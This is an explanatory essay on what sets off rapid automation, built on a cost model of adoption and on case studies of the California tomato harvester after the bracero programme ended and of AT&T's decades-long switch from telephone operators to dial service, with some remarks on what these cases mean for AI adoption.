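# What set off past waves of rapid automation, and whether the same causes apply to AI

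## How economists explain when automation happens

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person did before. Employers seldom automate as soon as they can. A workable machine may be available for years, sometimes decades, while most firms keep hiring people, and then an industry adopts it quickly. Economists who study this timing compare what a machine costs with what it saves, and look for events that shift the comparison for many firms at once. Such an event is a trigger, and four kinds recur. In a labour shortage, employers find too few workers at the going wage. In a quality failure, errors, delays or accidents in work done by people become too costly to tolerate. A capital subsidy is public money or tax treatment that makes machines or software cheaper relative to labour. A competitive threat is the fear of losing customers, or the whole business, to a rival that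 seems to have better technology or lower costs. Interest in the subject has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) programs now do much cognitive work, meaning work that produces information, judgement or communication.

The mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, is a standard example of the delay. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but American farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s, as Rhodes recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (2016). McCormick sold two in 1840, 29 in 1843 and, with his brothers, more than 5,000 in 1859.

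Economists distinguish between invention, which produces the machine, adoption, which is one user's decision to start using it, and diffusion, which is its spread among everyone who might use it. The reaper took a few years to invent, and a farmer could adopt it with a single purchase, but its diffusion took two decades to get going.

### The adoption condition

Stripped down, a firm automates a task when

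W > M + R + E

W is the wages saved in a year. M is the yearly cost of the machine, made up of its price spread over its working life, plus interest, power and repairs. R is the cost of reorganising the work around the machine, spread over the same years. E is the expected yearly cost of the machine's errors minus the yearly cost of people's errors in the same job, so it is negative if people's errors cost more.

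Automation saves less in wages when people still have to check the work, and Esposito and Zhang (2026) include this in their condition for automation in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. For each hour of human work it replaces, an AI system needs some computing, including retries, and *v* hours of human review and correction. The firm automates the task when the computing costs no more than (1 − *v*) times the hourly wage. If review takes 0.3 of an hour, a $10 rise in the wage adds only $7 to what the firm can afford to spend on computing, because reviewers' wages rise too. A labour shortage therefore encourages automation less when the machines need a lot of checking.

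The yearly cost of owning a machine depends partly on how much better buyers expect next year's model to be. Manuelli and Seshadri make this point about farm tractors in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. When tractors were improving fast, a farmer who bought one could expect its resale value to drop, and that loss was part of the cost of owning it.

It is easy to underestimate how much reorganisation new machines require. Most become profitable only after complementary changes to procedures, skills, standards and equipment. Factories that installed electric motors, for instance, later redesigned their layouts and production processes around them. In *Adoption of New Technology*, a survey of the economics of diffusion, Hall and Khan (2003) emphasise whether the firm can get workers with the right skills and whether its suppliers can build and adapt the equipment.

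*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds the risks of an AI system to its running cost before comparing it with an employee. These risks are unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. The employee also brings risks, of error, absence and resignation. Once risks are counted, an AI system that is cheap to run can easily cost more than an employee.

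Hall and Khan describe a firm's choice as one between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits of a machine arrive year by year, while much of the cost is paid at the start and can't be recovered. A firm that is unsure of the benefits therefore does well to wait until they exceed the costs by some margin. This margin, V, is the value of waiting, also in dollars a year. The condition for automating now becomes W > M + R + E + V. Hall and Khan cite some evidence for the margin. In a 1998 study of American manufacturing plants, Adela Luque found that measures of uncertainty helped predict which plants adopted robots and computer-aided design.

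### What each trigger changes

Suppose an office employs five clerks at $40,000 a year each, and a machine could do their work. The figures below are invented and are in dollars a year.

| Situation | W | M | R | E | V | Gain from automating now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trigger | 200,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | −20,000 |
| Labour shortage: wages rise by 15 percent | 230,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | +10,000 |
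| Quality failure: the clerks' mistakes cost 30,000 more | 200,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | +10,000 |
| Capital subsidy: the state pays a quarter of the machine's cost | 200,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | +10,000 |
| Competitive threat: waiting would lose 30,000 of profit to a rival | 200,000 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | −20,000 | +10,000 |

The machine is the same in every row of the table. A labour shortage raises the wages saved, and a subsidy lowers the machine's price. A quality failure makes human work worse, which lowers the machine's extra error cost. A competitive threat lowers the value of waiting, which can turn negative when delay loses customers. None of these triggers changes R, although a subsidy could if it also paid for training. A firm can therefore have good reasons to automate but lack the procedures and people to do it well.

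Competitive threat is the least certain of the four in theory. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, cites evidence from Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen that competition from Chinese imports encouraged innovation in the American and European firms it affected. He adds that no one could have known this in advance, because the competition also shrinks the industry that would use the new technology.

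The arithmetic also helps explain why automation can be sudden. In the basic model of Banerjee and colleagues, an entire task goes to whichever worker or system is cheapest after accounting for risk, so a small change in costs can shift all of it from people to machines. Firms with similar costs will tend to switch at about the same time. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) qualifies this for AI. Each improvement in a system's accuracy costs money, so the cheapest option may be to use a system that is less accurate than the job requires and have people do the rest. Such partial automation would make the change more gradual.

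The spread of tractors in the United States shows the effect of wages on a national scale. Farmers could buy tractors from about 1910, but adoption sped up only after 1940. Farm wages are a more likely explanation than tractor prices, which, adjusted for quality, fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed little afterwards. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made it expensive to keep horses and the people to work them. Manuelli and Seshadri put the observed prices, wages and interest rates into a model in which farmers maximise profit, with no delays from ignorance, habit or lack of credit. The model reproduced the spread of tractors from 1910 to 1960 quite closely.

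Other economists thought farmers had been too slow to adopt tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. Manuelli and Seshadri's model implies that a long delay is not by itself evidence that anyone was making a mistake, though Clarke may still be right about individual farmers.

### The dispute over scarce labour

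Economists have long argued about whether scarce labour brings new technology in general, and the tractor is only one case. John Hicks wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention", aimed at using less of whatever has become expensive. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the 19th century because American labour was scarcer. Robert Allen has since applied the idea to the Industrial Revolution. The spinning jenny, the water frame and the carding machine spread rapidly in Britain, where wages were high, and much more slowly in France and India, where they would have saved less money.

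Acemoglu accepts that labour scarcity can encourage technological advances but denies that it must. Scarcity makes workers more expensive, which encourages firms to use machines. It also leaves fewer workers to use any new technology and reduces the profits of the firms that might buy it. The outcome depends on how the technology affects the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker. Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it lowers that marginal product, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it raises it. Scarcity encourages advances in labour-saving technology and discourages advances in the complementary kind. Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology raises the marginal product of labour, so they predict the opposite of what Habakkuk claimed. Acemoglu thinks the effect may vary by period and industry. For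 example, labour-saving technology may have dominated in 19th-century Britain and America but may no longer do so.

San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, sets out two models of how the supply of labour affects invention. In the first, machines raise the output of every worker, as a better fertiliser does on a farm. More workers then mean a bigger market, so inventors earn more when labour is plentiful. In the second, the machine does the task instead of the worker. No employer will pay more for the machine than the wage, so a higher wage lets the inventor charge more and earn a larger profit. This holds only within a range. If wages are below the cost of making the machine, nobody invents it, and once wages pass the price the inventor would have charged anyway, further labour scarcity doesn't raise the inventor's profit. San's patent data from the end of the bracero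 programme, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms until 1964, fit the second model.

In Acemoglu's models, automation in the strict sense, where a machine takes over a task, tends to be labour saving. It is therefore reasonable to look for a labour shortage behind such automation, but a shortage is a poorer explanation for the spread of tools that help people do more. AI programs can be either kind of technology, depending on how a firm uses them. San adds that if AI displaces workers, labour becomes more plentiful and cheaper, which reduces the reward for inventing more labour-saving AI.

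### Measuring the speed of diffusion

The share of eventual users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as few potential users remain. Hall and Khan give two main explanations, which can both apply to the same machine. One is that users differ in how much they gain, so a falling price or a trigger leads them to adopt group by group, with the largest group in the middle. The other is that users are alike but learn about the technology from one another, so adoption spreads much like an infection.

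The usual equation for the S is the logistic curve. If *a* is the share who have adopted and *g* the growth rate, then

d*a*/d*t* = *g* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

New adoption is fastest when half of the eventual users have switched. The equation also implies that the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, *a*/(1 − *a*), grows at the constant rate *g*. At 10 percent adoption that ratio is 1/9 and at 90 percent it is 9, an 81-fold increase. The time this takes, the 10-to-90 time, is the natural logarithm of 81 divided by *g*:

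10-to-90 time = 4.39 / *g*

In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) compares a slow and a fast path of AI adoption, with growth rates of 0.30 and 1 a year. Adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast path. At the midpoint, users are switching at a rate of 7.5 percent of the eventual total per year on the slow path and 25 percent on the fast path.

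The slow path is close to the historical norm. Manuelli and Seshadri collect earlier estimates of how long innovations took to go from 10% to 90% adoption. It took about 15 years for one group of 21 innovations, and between 15 and 30 years for most of a larger set of 265. Steam locomotives took 54 years, while hybrid corn took between 4 and 12.

The percentages are shares of eventual users, whose number nobody knows while a technology is still spreading. If the estimate is too low, diffusion looks further along than it is. The measure also leaves out everything before the 10 percent mark. A machine can go little used for decades and then spread from 10 to 90 percent quickly, so the delay before a trigger and the spread after it need separate dates.

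### The trouble with famous cases

A list of past automation waves will make any trigger look more powerful than it is, because cases where the trigger didn't lead to automation leave less of a record. Examples include labor shortages that ended when employers raised pay and subsidies that paid for machines nobody used. Hall and Khan describe a study by Susan Helper of how American car-parts makers adopted computer-controlled machine tools. Among firms that stood to gain a lot in efficiency but had no stable customers, fewer than half bought the tools. Anyone who interviewed only the buyers would have heard about efficiency and missed the importance of a secure contract.

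Old technologies can keep improving after new ones appear. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, notes that sailing ships became much more productive during the 19th century, under pressure from steam, although students of diffusion often assume that the old technology stands still and the new one is better from the start. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, add that water remained a major source of power for American factories until the end of that century. They also caution that evidence from the last half-century alone may be a misleading guide to AI, because the changes in that period may have been too small, and suggest that the Industrial Revolution of about 1750 to 1850 may be the better parallel.

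Even a well-documented case may not have a single cause. In the clerks' office, neither a 5 percent wage rise nor a 10 percent subsidy on the machine would make it profitable alone. Together they would, by $2,000 a year, so neither can be singled out as the cause. Historians of the reaper have faced this problem for sixty years. The traditional explanation is that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain and drove up the price of wheat, a cause that fits none of the four triggers neatly. In the 1960s Paul David argued instead that most farms were too small for a reaper to pay until farms grew and railway building raised Midwestern wages relative to the price of the machine. Alan Olmstead replied that farmers shared reapers, and that the machines sold in the 1860s were much better than the crude, unreliable ones of the 1830s. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, then found a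 surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers, which counts against farm size as the main barrier. Wheat prices, wages and better machines all remain possible causes, and all three were changing in ways that favored adoption.

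## California's tomato harvest after the labour supply was cut in 1964

In the early 1960s, most of the people who picked California's canning tomatoes were Mexican men on short contracts. They came under the bracero programme, which the United States and Mexico set up in 1942 as a wartime measure and which later supplied workers almost entirely to farms. Runsten and LeVeen (1981), in *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, put the braceros' share of the tomato workforce at 80 to 90 percent at the peak of the harvest in the programme's last years.

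The US government ended the bracero programme, which brought in Mexican contract workers, hoping to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration increased the wage that farmers had to offer braceros, and the Johnson administration let the last agreement end on 31 December 1964. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) describes the end of the programme as the exclusion of almost half a million workers. That was the yearly number at the programme's height in the 1950s, but it had fallen to about 179,000 by 1964, according to Mexican government records cited in the paper. The shortage thus built up over several years, and tomato growers still got some Mexican contract workers for the 1965 harvest.

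### The machine and the tomato

Hand crews went through a tomato field three to six times, picking only the ripe fruit each time. A machine that cuts down the whole plant gets only one pass, so the fruit has to ripen all at once. It also has to survive rough handling. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began work on such a tomato in the 1940s, and in 1949 he teamed up with Coby Lorenzen, an engineer, who designed the harvester. It cut the plants just below the soil, shook off the fruit and carried it on belts past workers who threw out the bad ones. For years it crushed most of the tomatoes. De la Peña (2013) quotes a professor who remembered the two men as "kind of the laughing stock around here". In 1959 they had a thick-skinned, oval tomato, the VF-145, and a machine that could pick it.

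Growers showed little interest in the machine before 1959, since braceros were plentiful and their wages hardly changed during the 1950s. The growers' association gave Hanna only small grants (for example, $1,000 in 1956) until debate in Congress in 1959 suggested that the supply of braceros might end. It then paid for a crash programme. The prospect of a shortage therefore sped up the machine's development five years before the shortage itself. Harvesters were on sale by 1961. That year, 25 of them picked about half of one percent of California's crop, according to *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), The Henry Ford museum's history of the machine.

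The technology was still unfinished when growers adopted it, but it worked just well enough to use. Nearly all the harvesters from the first year of mass production went back to the workshop for repairs. The new tomatoes still ripened too unevenly and broke too easily, and Runsten and LeVeen write that breeders did not solve these problems until after 1970.

### From 3.5 to 92 percent in four years

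Runsten and LeVeen reprint yearly figures for the harvest. The two wage columns are indexes, with 1960 as 100.

| Harvest | Share picked by machine (percent) | Weeks of work per 1,000 tons | Wages in California's tomato harvest | US farm wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5 | 158 | 105 | 103 |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 125 | 96 | 105 |
| 1963 | 1.3 | 125 | 101 | 108 |
| 1964 | 3.5 | 126 | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 20 | 108 | 131 | 118 |
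| 1966 | 70 | 92 | 138 | 126 |
| 1967 | 80 | 78 | 135 | 139 |
| 1968 | 92 | 60 | 155 | 150 |
| 1969 | 98 | 54 | 168 | 166 |
| 1970 | 100 | 46 | 169 | 179 |

The share of the crop harvested by machine rose from 10 to 90 percent in between three and four years, even faster than the spread of hybrid corn. Other accounts give slightly different figures, but they don't change this result much. De la Peña gives about 1 percent for 1963 and 95 percent for 1968, when more than 1,450 machines were in use, and The Henry Ford gives 99.9 percent for 1970.

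These figures are shares of the crop, though, and many growers gave up tomatoes instead of adopting the harvester. An early harvester could cover about 100 acres in a season, and in 1964 some 65 percent of California's canning-tomato growers had fewer acres than that. By 1971 the number of tomato farmers had fallen by 82 percent. Adoption was fast partly because the growers who would have been slowest to buy a harvester had stopped growing tomatoes.

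A 1970 study by Schmitz and Seckler, cited by Runsten and LeVeen, estimated that the harvester saved $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after paying for the machine. Tomatoes had sold for about $25 a ton in 1964. But growers could not switch on their own, because almost all of them sold under contract to canners, who specified the seed and the quality they would accept. To take machine-picked fruit, a canner had to convert its plant to handle bulk bins, wash and sort more, and change its hours. Canners therefore bore much of the cost of reorganising, even when growers bought the machines. Runsten and LeVeen argue that the end of the bracero programme mattered largely because it removed the canners' reason to refuse machine-picked fruit. Once the big canners agreed to take it, growers adopted the harvester quickly, and some canners bought harvesters and leased them to their growers.

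They also doubt that "shortage" is the right word. Growers were short of people willing to work for very low wages in poor conditions, and strikes had reached the tomato fields in 1960 and 1961. On this view, growers mechanised partly to keep control of the harvest as unions grew stronger. The sorting belt set the pace of work, and growers could staff it with women from nearby towns for less than they paid pickers. This is a reasonable addition to the usual explanation but doesn't replace it, because losing the braceros made the strikes and wage demands hard to resist.

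Yields fell as growers rushed to mechanize, from 21 tons an acre in 1964 to 17.1 in 1967, then recovered to 21.2 in 1968 and 23.8 in 1970. Weather may explain some of the drop, but uneven ripening would also be likely to cause losses of this kind.

### What happened to farm wages

Wages in the tomato harvest rose by 26 percent between 1964 and 1965, while US farm wages rose by about 4 percent, but by 1967 the tomato wage index was back below the national one. Supporters of ending the programme could point to early rises like this as proof that ending it had worked. The comparison with national wages is rough, because the tomato workforce was also changing from pickers to sorters.

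Clemens and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They used government archives to work out how many braceros each state had employed, then grouped the states by how much they had relied on them. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm labour in 1955. Some states had a smaller share, and the rest had none. If the policy worked as intended, wages and jobs for Americans should have grown faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most braceros.

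To see how much faster, they calculated what would have happened if farmers had adapted in different ways. Let *B*/*L* be the braceros' share of a state's seasonal farm workers. Then, approximately,

percentage rise in wages = *e* · (*B*/*L*) · 100

With typical figures for post-war American agriculture, *e* is about 0.4 if farmers can change nothing, and about 0.1 if they can buy more of the equipment they already use. In a state where *B*/*L* was 0.3, wages should have risen by 12 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. If farmers can also switch to a different technique, *e* may be zero.

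Wages can stay the same after workers leave if farmers are using two techniques side by side. Suppose that hand picking takes five workers for every ten acres and machine picking takes one, and that a district has 100 acres and 42 workers. Everyone has work if crews pick 80 acres by hand and machines pick 20. If 12 workers leave, the other 30 all have work when hand crews pick 50 acres and machines pick 50. Each technique still uses the same number of workers per acre, so one more worker adds as much to the harvest as before, and farmers have no reason to pay more. They respond to the shortage by using more machines instead of raising wages. This holds only while some acres remain to switch and farmers can get machines at the usual price. Tomato growers had switched every acre by 1970.

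If no machine exists for a crop, wages can rise only until farmers do better by planting something else or leaving the land idle. Output of that crop then falls.

Clemens and colleagues found no sign of the intended gains. Farm wages followed similar paths in the high-exposure and low-exposure states, and after 1964 they grew faster in the states that had never had braceros. For a state with a bracero share of 0.3, their estimate implies a fall in hourly wages of about 2.5 percent, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 6 percent to a rise of 1 percent. That rules out both the 12 percent and the 3 percent gains. The evidence on jobs is much weaker. For the same state, the range for domestic seasonal employment runs from a loss of about a third to a gain of nearly a quarter, measured in logarithms, so the policy could have created a fair number of jobs without the study detecting them.

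Other economists have since examined this work. Kaestner (2020), in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms*, argued that the wage and employment data were too poor to reveal an effect. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020), in *Comment on Kaestner*, replied that he had not reanalysed their publicly available data and had ignored robustness checks already in the paper. Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results. They found no compelling reason to reject those results but thought the margins of error too wide to conclude that the effect was exactly zero, which seems right, especially for employment.

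Braceros probably did not prevent a labour shortage by staying on or coming back illegally. Mexican records show that more than 99.5 percent of those who came in 1963 and 1964 went home, and US border arrests barely rose in the next few years. Arrests are an imperfect guide to how many people crossed, and Runsten and LeVeen describe a large inflow of unauthorised workers during the 1960s. But a full replacement of the braceros in 1965 would have been hard to miss.

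### Crops with a machine and crops without one

Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio to test whether the labour shortage caused the switch to harvesters or the machine had simply become good enough by 1965. Ohio, the only other state with yearly figures for tomato harvesters, had employed almost no braceros and saw no comparable jump in harvester use. But Runsten and LeVeen give several other reasons why Ohio's growers held back, which weakens the evidence that the shortage was the cause. These include smaller farms, wetter weather, different tomato varieties and canners who made juice and soup. Ohio's growers adopted the harvester later, when a canner facing a strike by farm workers pushed them to do so.

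Votes in Congress are evidence against reverse causation, in which farmers stopped supporting the bracero programme once they had machines. Support collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not depend on braceros.

Clemens and colleagues find that cotton and sugar beet, which also had machines available, mechanised faster where more braceros had left. But both crops were well on the way to mechanising before the programme ended. Machines already picked 78 percent of upland cotton in 1964, up from 8 percent in 1950. Sugar-beet growers had mechanised their harvest by 1958, leaving only thinning and weeding to be done by hand. The state figures for those jobs stop in 1965, one year after the programme ended, which is too soon to show much. In California, workers still did 40 percent of the thinning and 90 percent of the hoeing by hand in 1976. Thinning falls in spring,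 when other crops need few workers, so beet growers were under less pressure to mechanise than tomato growers.

An earlier labour shortage, in sugar beet, provides better evidence. In 1942, with workers away at war, California's beet acreage fell from 170,000 to 70,000 acres. The next year growers took up a crude new harvester, and the sugar companies accepted the badly trimmed beets it produced. By the end of the war California had mechanised its whole beet harvest. The tomato harvest was mechanised in much the same way, with processors again lowering their standards, and many tomato growers also grew beets.

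No machine was available for most other bracero crops. After 1964, production of asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers fell in the exposed states relative to the others, and stayed lower. In tomatoes and cotton the relative decline was small and brief. Runsten and LeVeen report that strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, in which a family works a plot for part of the proceeds, while lettuce and lemon growers reorganised their crews to get more from fewer people. They also describe how white asparagus production moved abroad. American production for canning fell from 65 million pounds in 1964 to 6 million in 1970, while Taiwan, which had started exporting only in 1963, took over the West German market.

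Growers of different crops lost their bracero workers at about the same time, but only those with a workable machine automated quickly. A labour shortage can bring an existing machine into use within a few harvests. Where no workable machine exists, the work shrinks, moves elsewhere or is done by people hired on different terms.

Mechanisation could also spread from one crop to the next. Workers used to arrive early for California's cotton harvest and pick grapes while they waited. When machines began picking the cotton, many workers stopped coming, and the grape growers, short of pickers, began developing a grape harvester. In the early 1960s, prune growers in Santa Clara County resisted a machine because they thought that without prune work to offer, they would struggle to find people to pick apricots.

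### Whether the shortage produced new machines

Inventing a new harvester is a slower response to a labour shortage than buying an existing one. San measured invention by searching the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops. He found 2,563 patents for harvesting and mowing equipment between 1948 and 1985, and compared crops by how much they had relied on foreign workers in 1964. Foreign workers' share of seasonal labour ranged from 2 percent in tobacco to 55 percent in lettuce.

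Before 1965, patenting followed similar trends in crops that relied more on foreign labour and those that relied less on it. Afterwards it rose in the more reliant crops. For each extra percentage point in the foreign share of its labour, a crop gained about 3.3 percent more patents a year. A crop with a share one standard deviation higher, or about 16 points, gained roughly 71 percent more, which is nearly three extra patents a year on an average of four. The effect peaked within three or four years and lasted at least fifteen. San suggests that some early patents were for ideas inventors already had, but it is hard to explain such a lasting effect that way.

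Patents increased mainly for the tasks that had used the most labour. Harvesting took about half of the labour in these crops, and patents for harvesting equipment rose strongly with exposure to the labour cut. Working the soil took about 15 percent, and the estimated effect on patents for that equipment was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. This pattern would be expected if inventors were trying to replace labour, and not just improve farming in general.

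Inventors may respond to a labour shortage with patents straight away but take years to produce anything that growers can use. Lettuce growers, for example, kept cutting by hand even though their crop had the highest share of foreign workers.

The new technology did not make farmers better off than they had been with braceros. San found that farm values fell in the more exposed counties relative to others in the bracero states, and remained lower into the 1980s. So picking by hand had been the more profitable choice for many growers while braceros were available at the old wage, and there is little support here for the idea that they had overlooked a better one.

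### Evidence from a flood and from factories

In *When the Levee Breaks* (2014), Hornbeck and Naidu found a similar response to the Mississippi flood of 1927. The flood drove many Black farm workers out of the flooded counties, and many never came back. Landowners there later used more machinery than those in similar counties nearby. According to San, the value of their land also fell, so they too seem to have lost more from the missing workers than they gained from the machines.

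In a 2011 paper, Ethan Lewis, who co-wrote the bracero study, found that American factories were slower to install automated machinery in cities where immigration had increased the supply of less-skilled workers. This shows the same effect outside agriculture and in reverse, with plentiful labour delaying the adoption of machines.

Both studies are about adopting technology that other firms already used, so they offer little evidence about jobs for which no machine exists. San also warns that new technology may be more likely to replace workers in farming than in other industries, so his result may not apply elsewhere.

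### The pickers and the university

The tomato harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. Most of those who lost the work were braceros, who had no vote in the United States and had already gone home. Expansion created other jobs, in canning and trucking for example. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that these roughly equalled the jobs lost, but few pickers were likely to get the new ones. About 80 percent of the new harvest workers were women, who sorted fruit on the machines for 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers earned.

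Schmitz and Seckler concluded that the harvester saved enough money to compensate the displaced workers for their lost wages and still leave a considerable surplus, but nobody paid the workers any compensation. The tomato harvester became a standard example of how a policy can pass the economist's test of producing more gains than losses while the losers get nothing.

Growers automated sorting soon afterwards, again when labour had become more expensive and a machine was ready for use. In 1974 the United Farm Workers union struck at the height of the season and won an extra 50 cents an hour, and a California law of 1975 gave farm workers the right to organise. Growers responded with electronic sorters, which used a light sensor to reject bad fruit. These handled 19 percent of the crop in 1976, about 35 percent in 1977 and almost all of it by 1981, eliminating 12,000 to 14,000 jobs.

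Public money had paid for much of the original research, so the displaced workers and small growers had someone to hold responsible. The union took their case to the Regents, the university's governing board. In The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*, the union argued that it did not oppose mechanisation, but that the university had done only half the job. In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group of small farmers and farm workers, and several individual workers sued the university. The California Court of Appeal's *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989) puts the number of individual workers at 19, while the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* puts it at 15. They claimed that mechanisation research favoured large agricultural businesses at the expense of small farmers and consumers, and so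 broke the Hatch Act, the federal law that funds agricultural research stations.

The university opened a Small Farm Center the same year. Around the same time, the US Secretary of Agriculture cancelled federal funding for research on labour-saving farm machinery in California. In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh of the Alameda County Superior Court ordered the university to change the focus of its farm research, and the university's lawyer said he expected a higher court to overturn the decision. The Court of Appeal took up the Hatch Act claim in 1989, when machines had been picking most of California's canning tomatoes for 23 years.

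## AT&T's slow replacement of telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for much of the 20th century, took almost sixty years to replace the operators who connected local calls, even though its engineers had been recommending the change since 1917. California's tomato growers, by contrast, mechanised their harvest within about four years of losing most of their usual workers.

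An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a switch that could do this without an operator. According to a story that may not be true, the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls. In later versions, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange, the building where a district's lines met. The pulses moved a series of switches until the two lines were connected.

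*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to explain why the company took so long to replace its operators. AT&T's first trials, in the early 1900s, showed that automatic equipment was no cheaper or better than operators. Engineers tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907, but it took another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T recommended dial service for large cities with several exchanges, expecting to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators there. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

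Dial service reached 32 percent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978. A logistic curve through the 1930 and 1940 figures implies that dial service took about 38 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of telephones, compared with three or four years for the tomato harvester's equivalent spread. The estimate is rough because the Depression slowed new installations in the 1930s. A wartime copper shortage then almost stopped them, but neither interruption lasted long enough to explain the whole delay.

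### Why switchboards struggled in large cities

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers. With *Q* subscribers,

possible connections = *Q* · (*Q* − 1) / 2

Doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the number of possible connections between them. A hundred subscribers can make 4,950 different connections, 10,000 can make about 50 million, and 45,000 can make more than a billion.

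Most of those calls never take place, so the formula does not directly measure an operator's work. But each call did take more work in a large network. Usually one operator took the caller's request and passed it to a second, who rang the other subscriber, and calls between exchanges sometimes needed a third. Operators in large cities also had to learn more exchange names and switchboard positions.

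This problem is hard to see in national figures. The telephone industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, so labour per call was falling before AT&T decided to automate. These totals include small towns and all kinds of employees, and could hide rising costs in the big cities. W. G. Freeman, who wrote an internal history of the new equipment in 1937, thought manual service had been fast and dependable in exchanges of nearly every size. AT&T's engineers seem to have worried more about the future. At a company conference in 1916, one of them argued that AT&T needed machine switching to meet later demand.

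### Was there a shortage of operators?

Freeman listed three pressures on AT&T in the late 1910s: the complexity of manual service, a limited supply of operators and rising wages. By the 1920s the company was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. As many as 40 percent of them left each year. In 1930 an AT&T manager warned that, if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

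AT&T made hiring harder by recruiting mainly young, white, American-born women, expecting them to live with their families, and hiring no Black operators until after 1940.

If a shortage of workers drove the change, cities where young women were hardest to hire should have switched to dial first. To test this, Feigenbaum and Gross collected conversion dates from company records and local newspapers and compared them with census data for almost 3,000 cities. The last column below covers white, American-born women aged 16 to 25.

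| City's first conversion to dial | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 | Young women with jobs in 1910 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–25 | 62 | 117,000 | 41 |
| 1926–30 | 114 | 44,000 | 40 |
| 1931–35 | 67 | 18,000 | 44 |
| 1936–40 | 60 | 9,000 | 37 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 | 35 |

Young women were somewhat more likely to have jobs in the cities that converted before 1940, but these cities were also larger. Once Feigenbaum and Gross accounted for population, young women's employment rate did not help predict whether or when a city converted. The rate also didn't change noticeably in the years before conversion, although the share of young women working as telephone operators rose by about a quarter in the decade before a city converted.

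This is good evidence against the idea that AT&T automated wherever the local labour market was tight. It doesn't rule out a shortage caused by the company's own growth, since a firm can run short of suitable recruits while the overall employment rate stays the same. A comparison between cities also can't detect a pressure that affected all of them, such as a national rise in operators' wages. But AT&T never lost its workers all at once, as the tomato growers did. It faced a growing cost that it could bear for another year, and it could automate first where that cost was highest.

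### Everything that depended on the switchboard

AT&T had designed its whole business around operators, so replacing them with switches also required reorganising the business. The cost of that reorganisation is R in the adoption condition.

Customers needed new handsets with dials, and Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, had to learn to make automatic switches in large numbers. Some exchanges needed new buildings. Large cities converted one exchange at a time, often over many years, so engineers had to design equipment that could pass calls between dial and manual exchanges.

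Telephone numbers were a less obvious problem. In a city with several exchanges, a caller gave the operator an exchange name and a four-digit number, but a dial with ten numbered positions could not send a name. AT&T added letters to the dial so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. It then had to assign new numbers and print new directories.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers, handled emergencies and helped callers who had reached the wrong person. Someone still had to do this work after a conversion. Exchanges employed fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. They also had more managers for a smaller staff, perhaps because one supervisor could no longer watch a whole row of operators doing the same job. In the months before a conversion, exchanges needed temporary operators to fill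 jobs that were about to disappear.

AT&T used newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial. Some customers were annoyed at having to do the operator's work themselves. The company also spent less on wages and more on equipment, and it needed regulators' approval to change its prices.

Preparing an exchange for conversion typically took two to three years. The conversion itself took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the switchboard and connected them to the new equipment.

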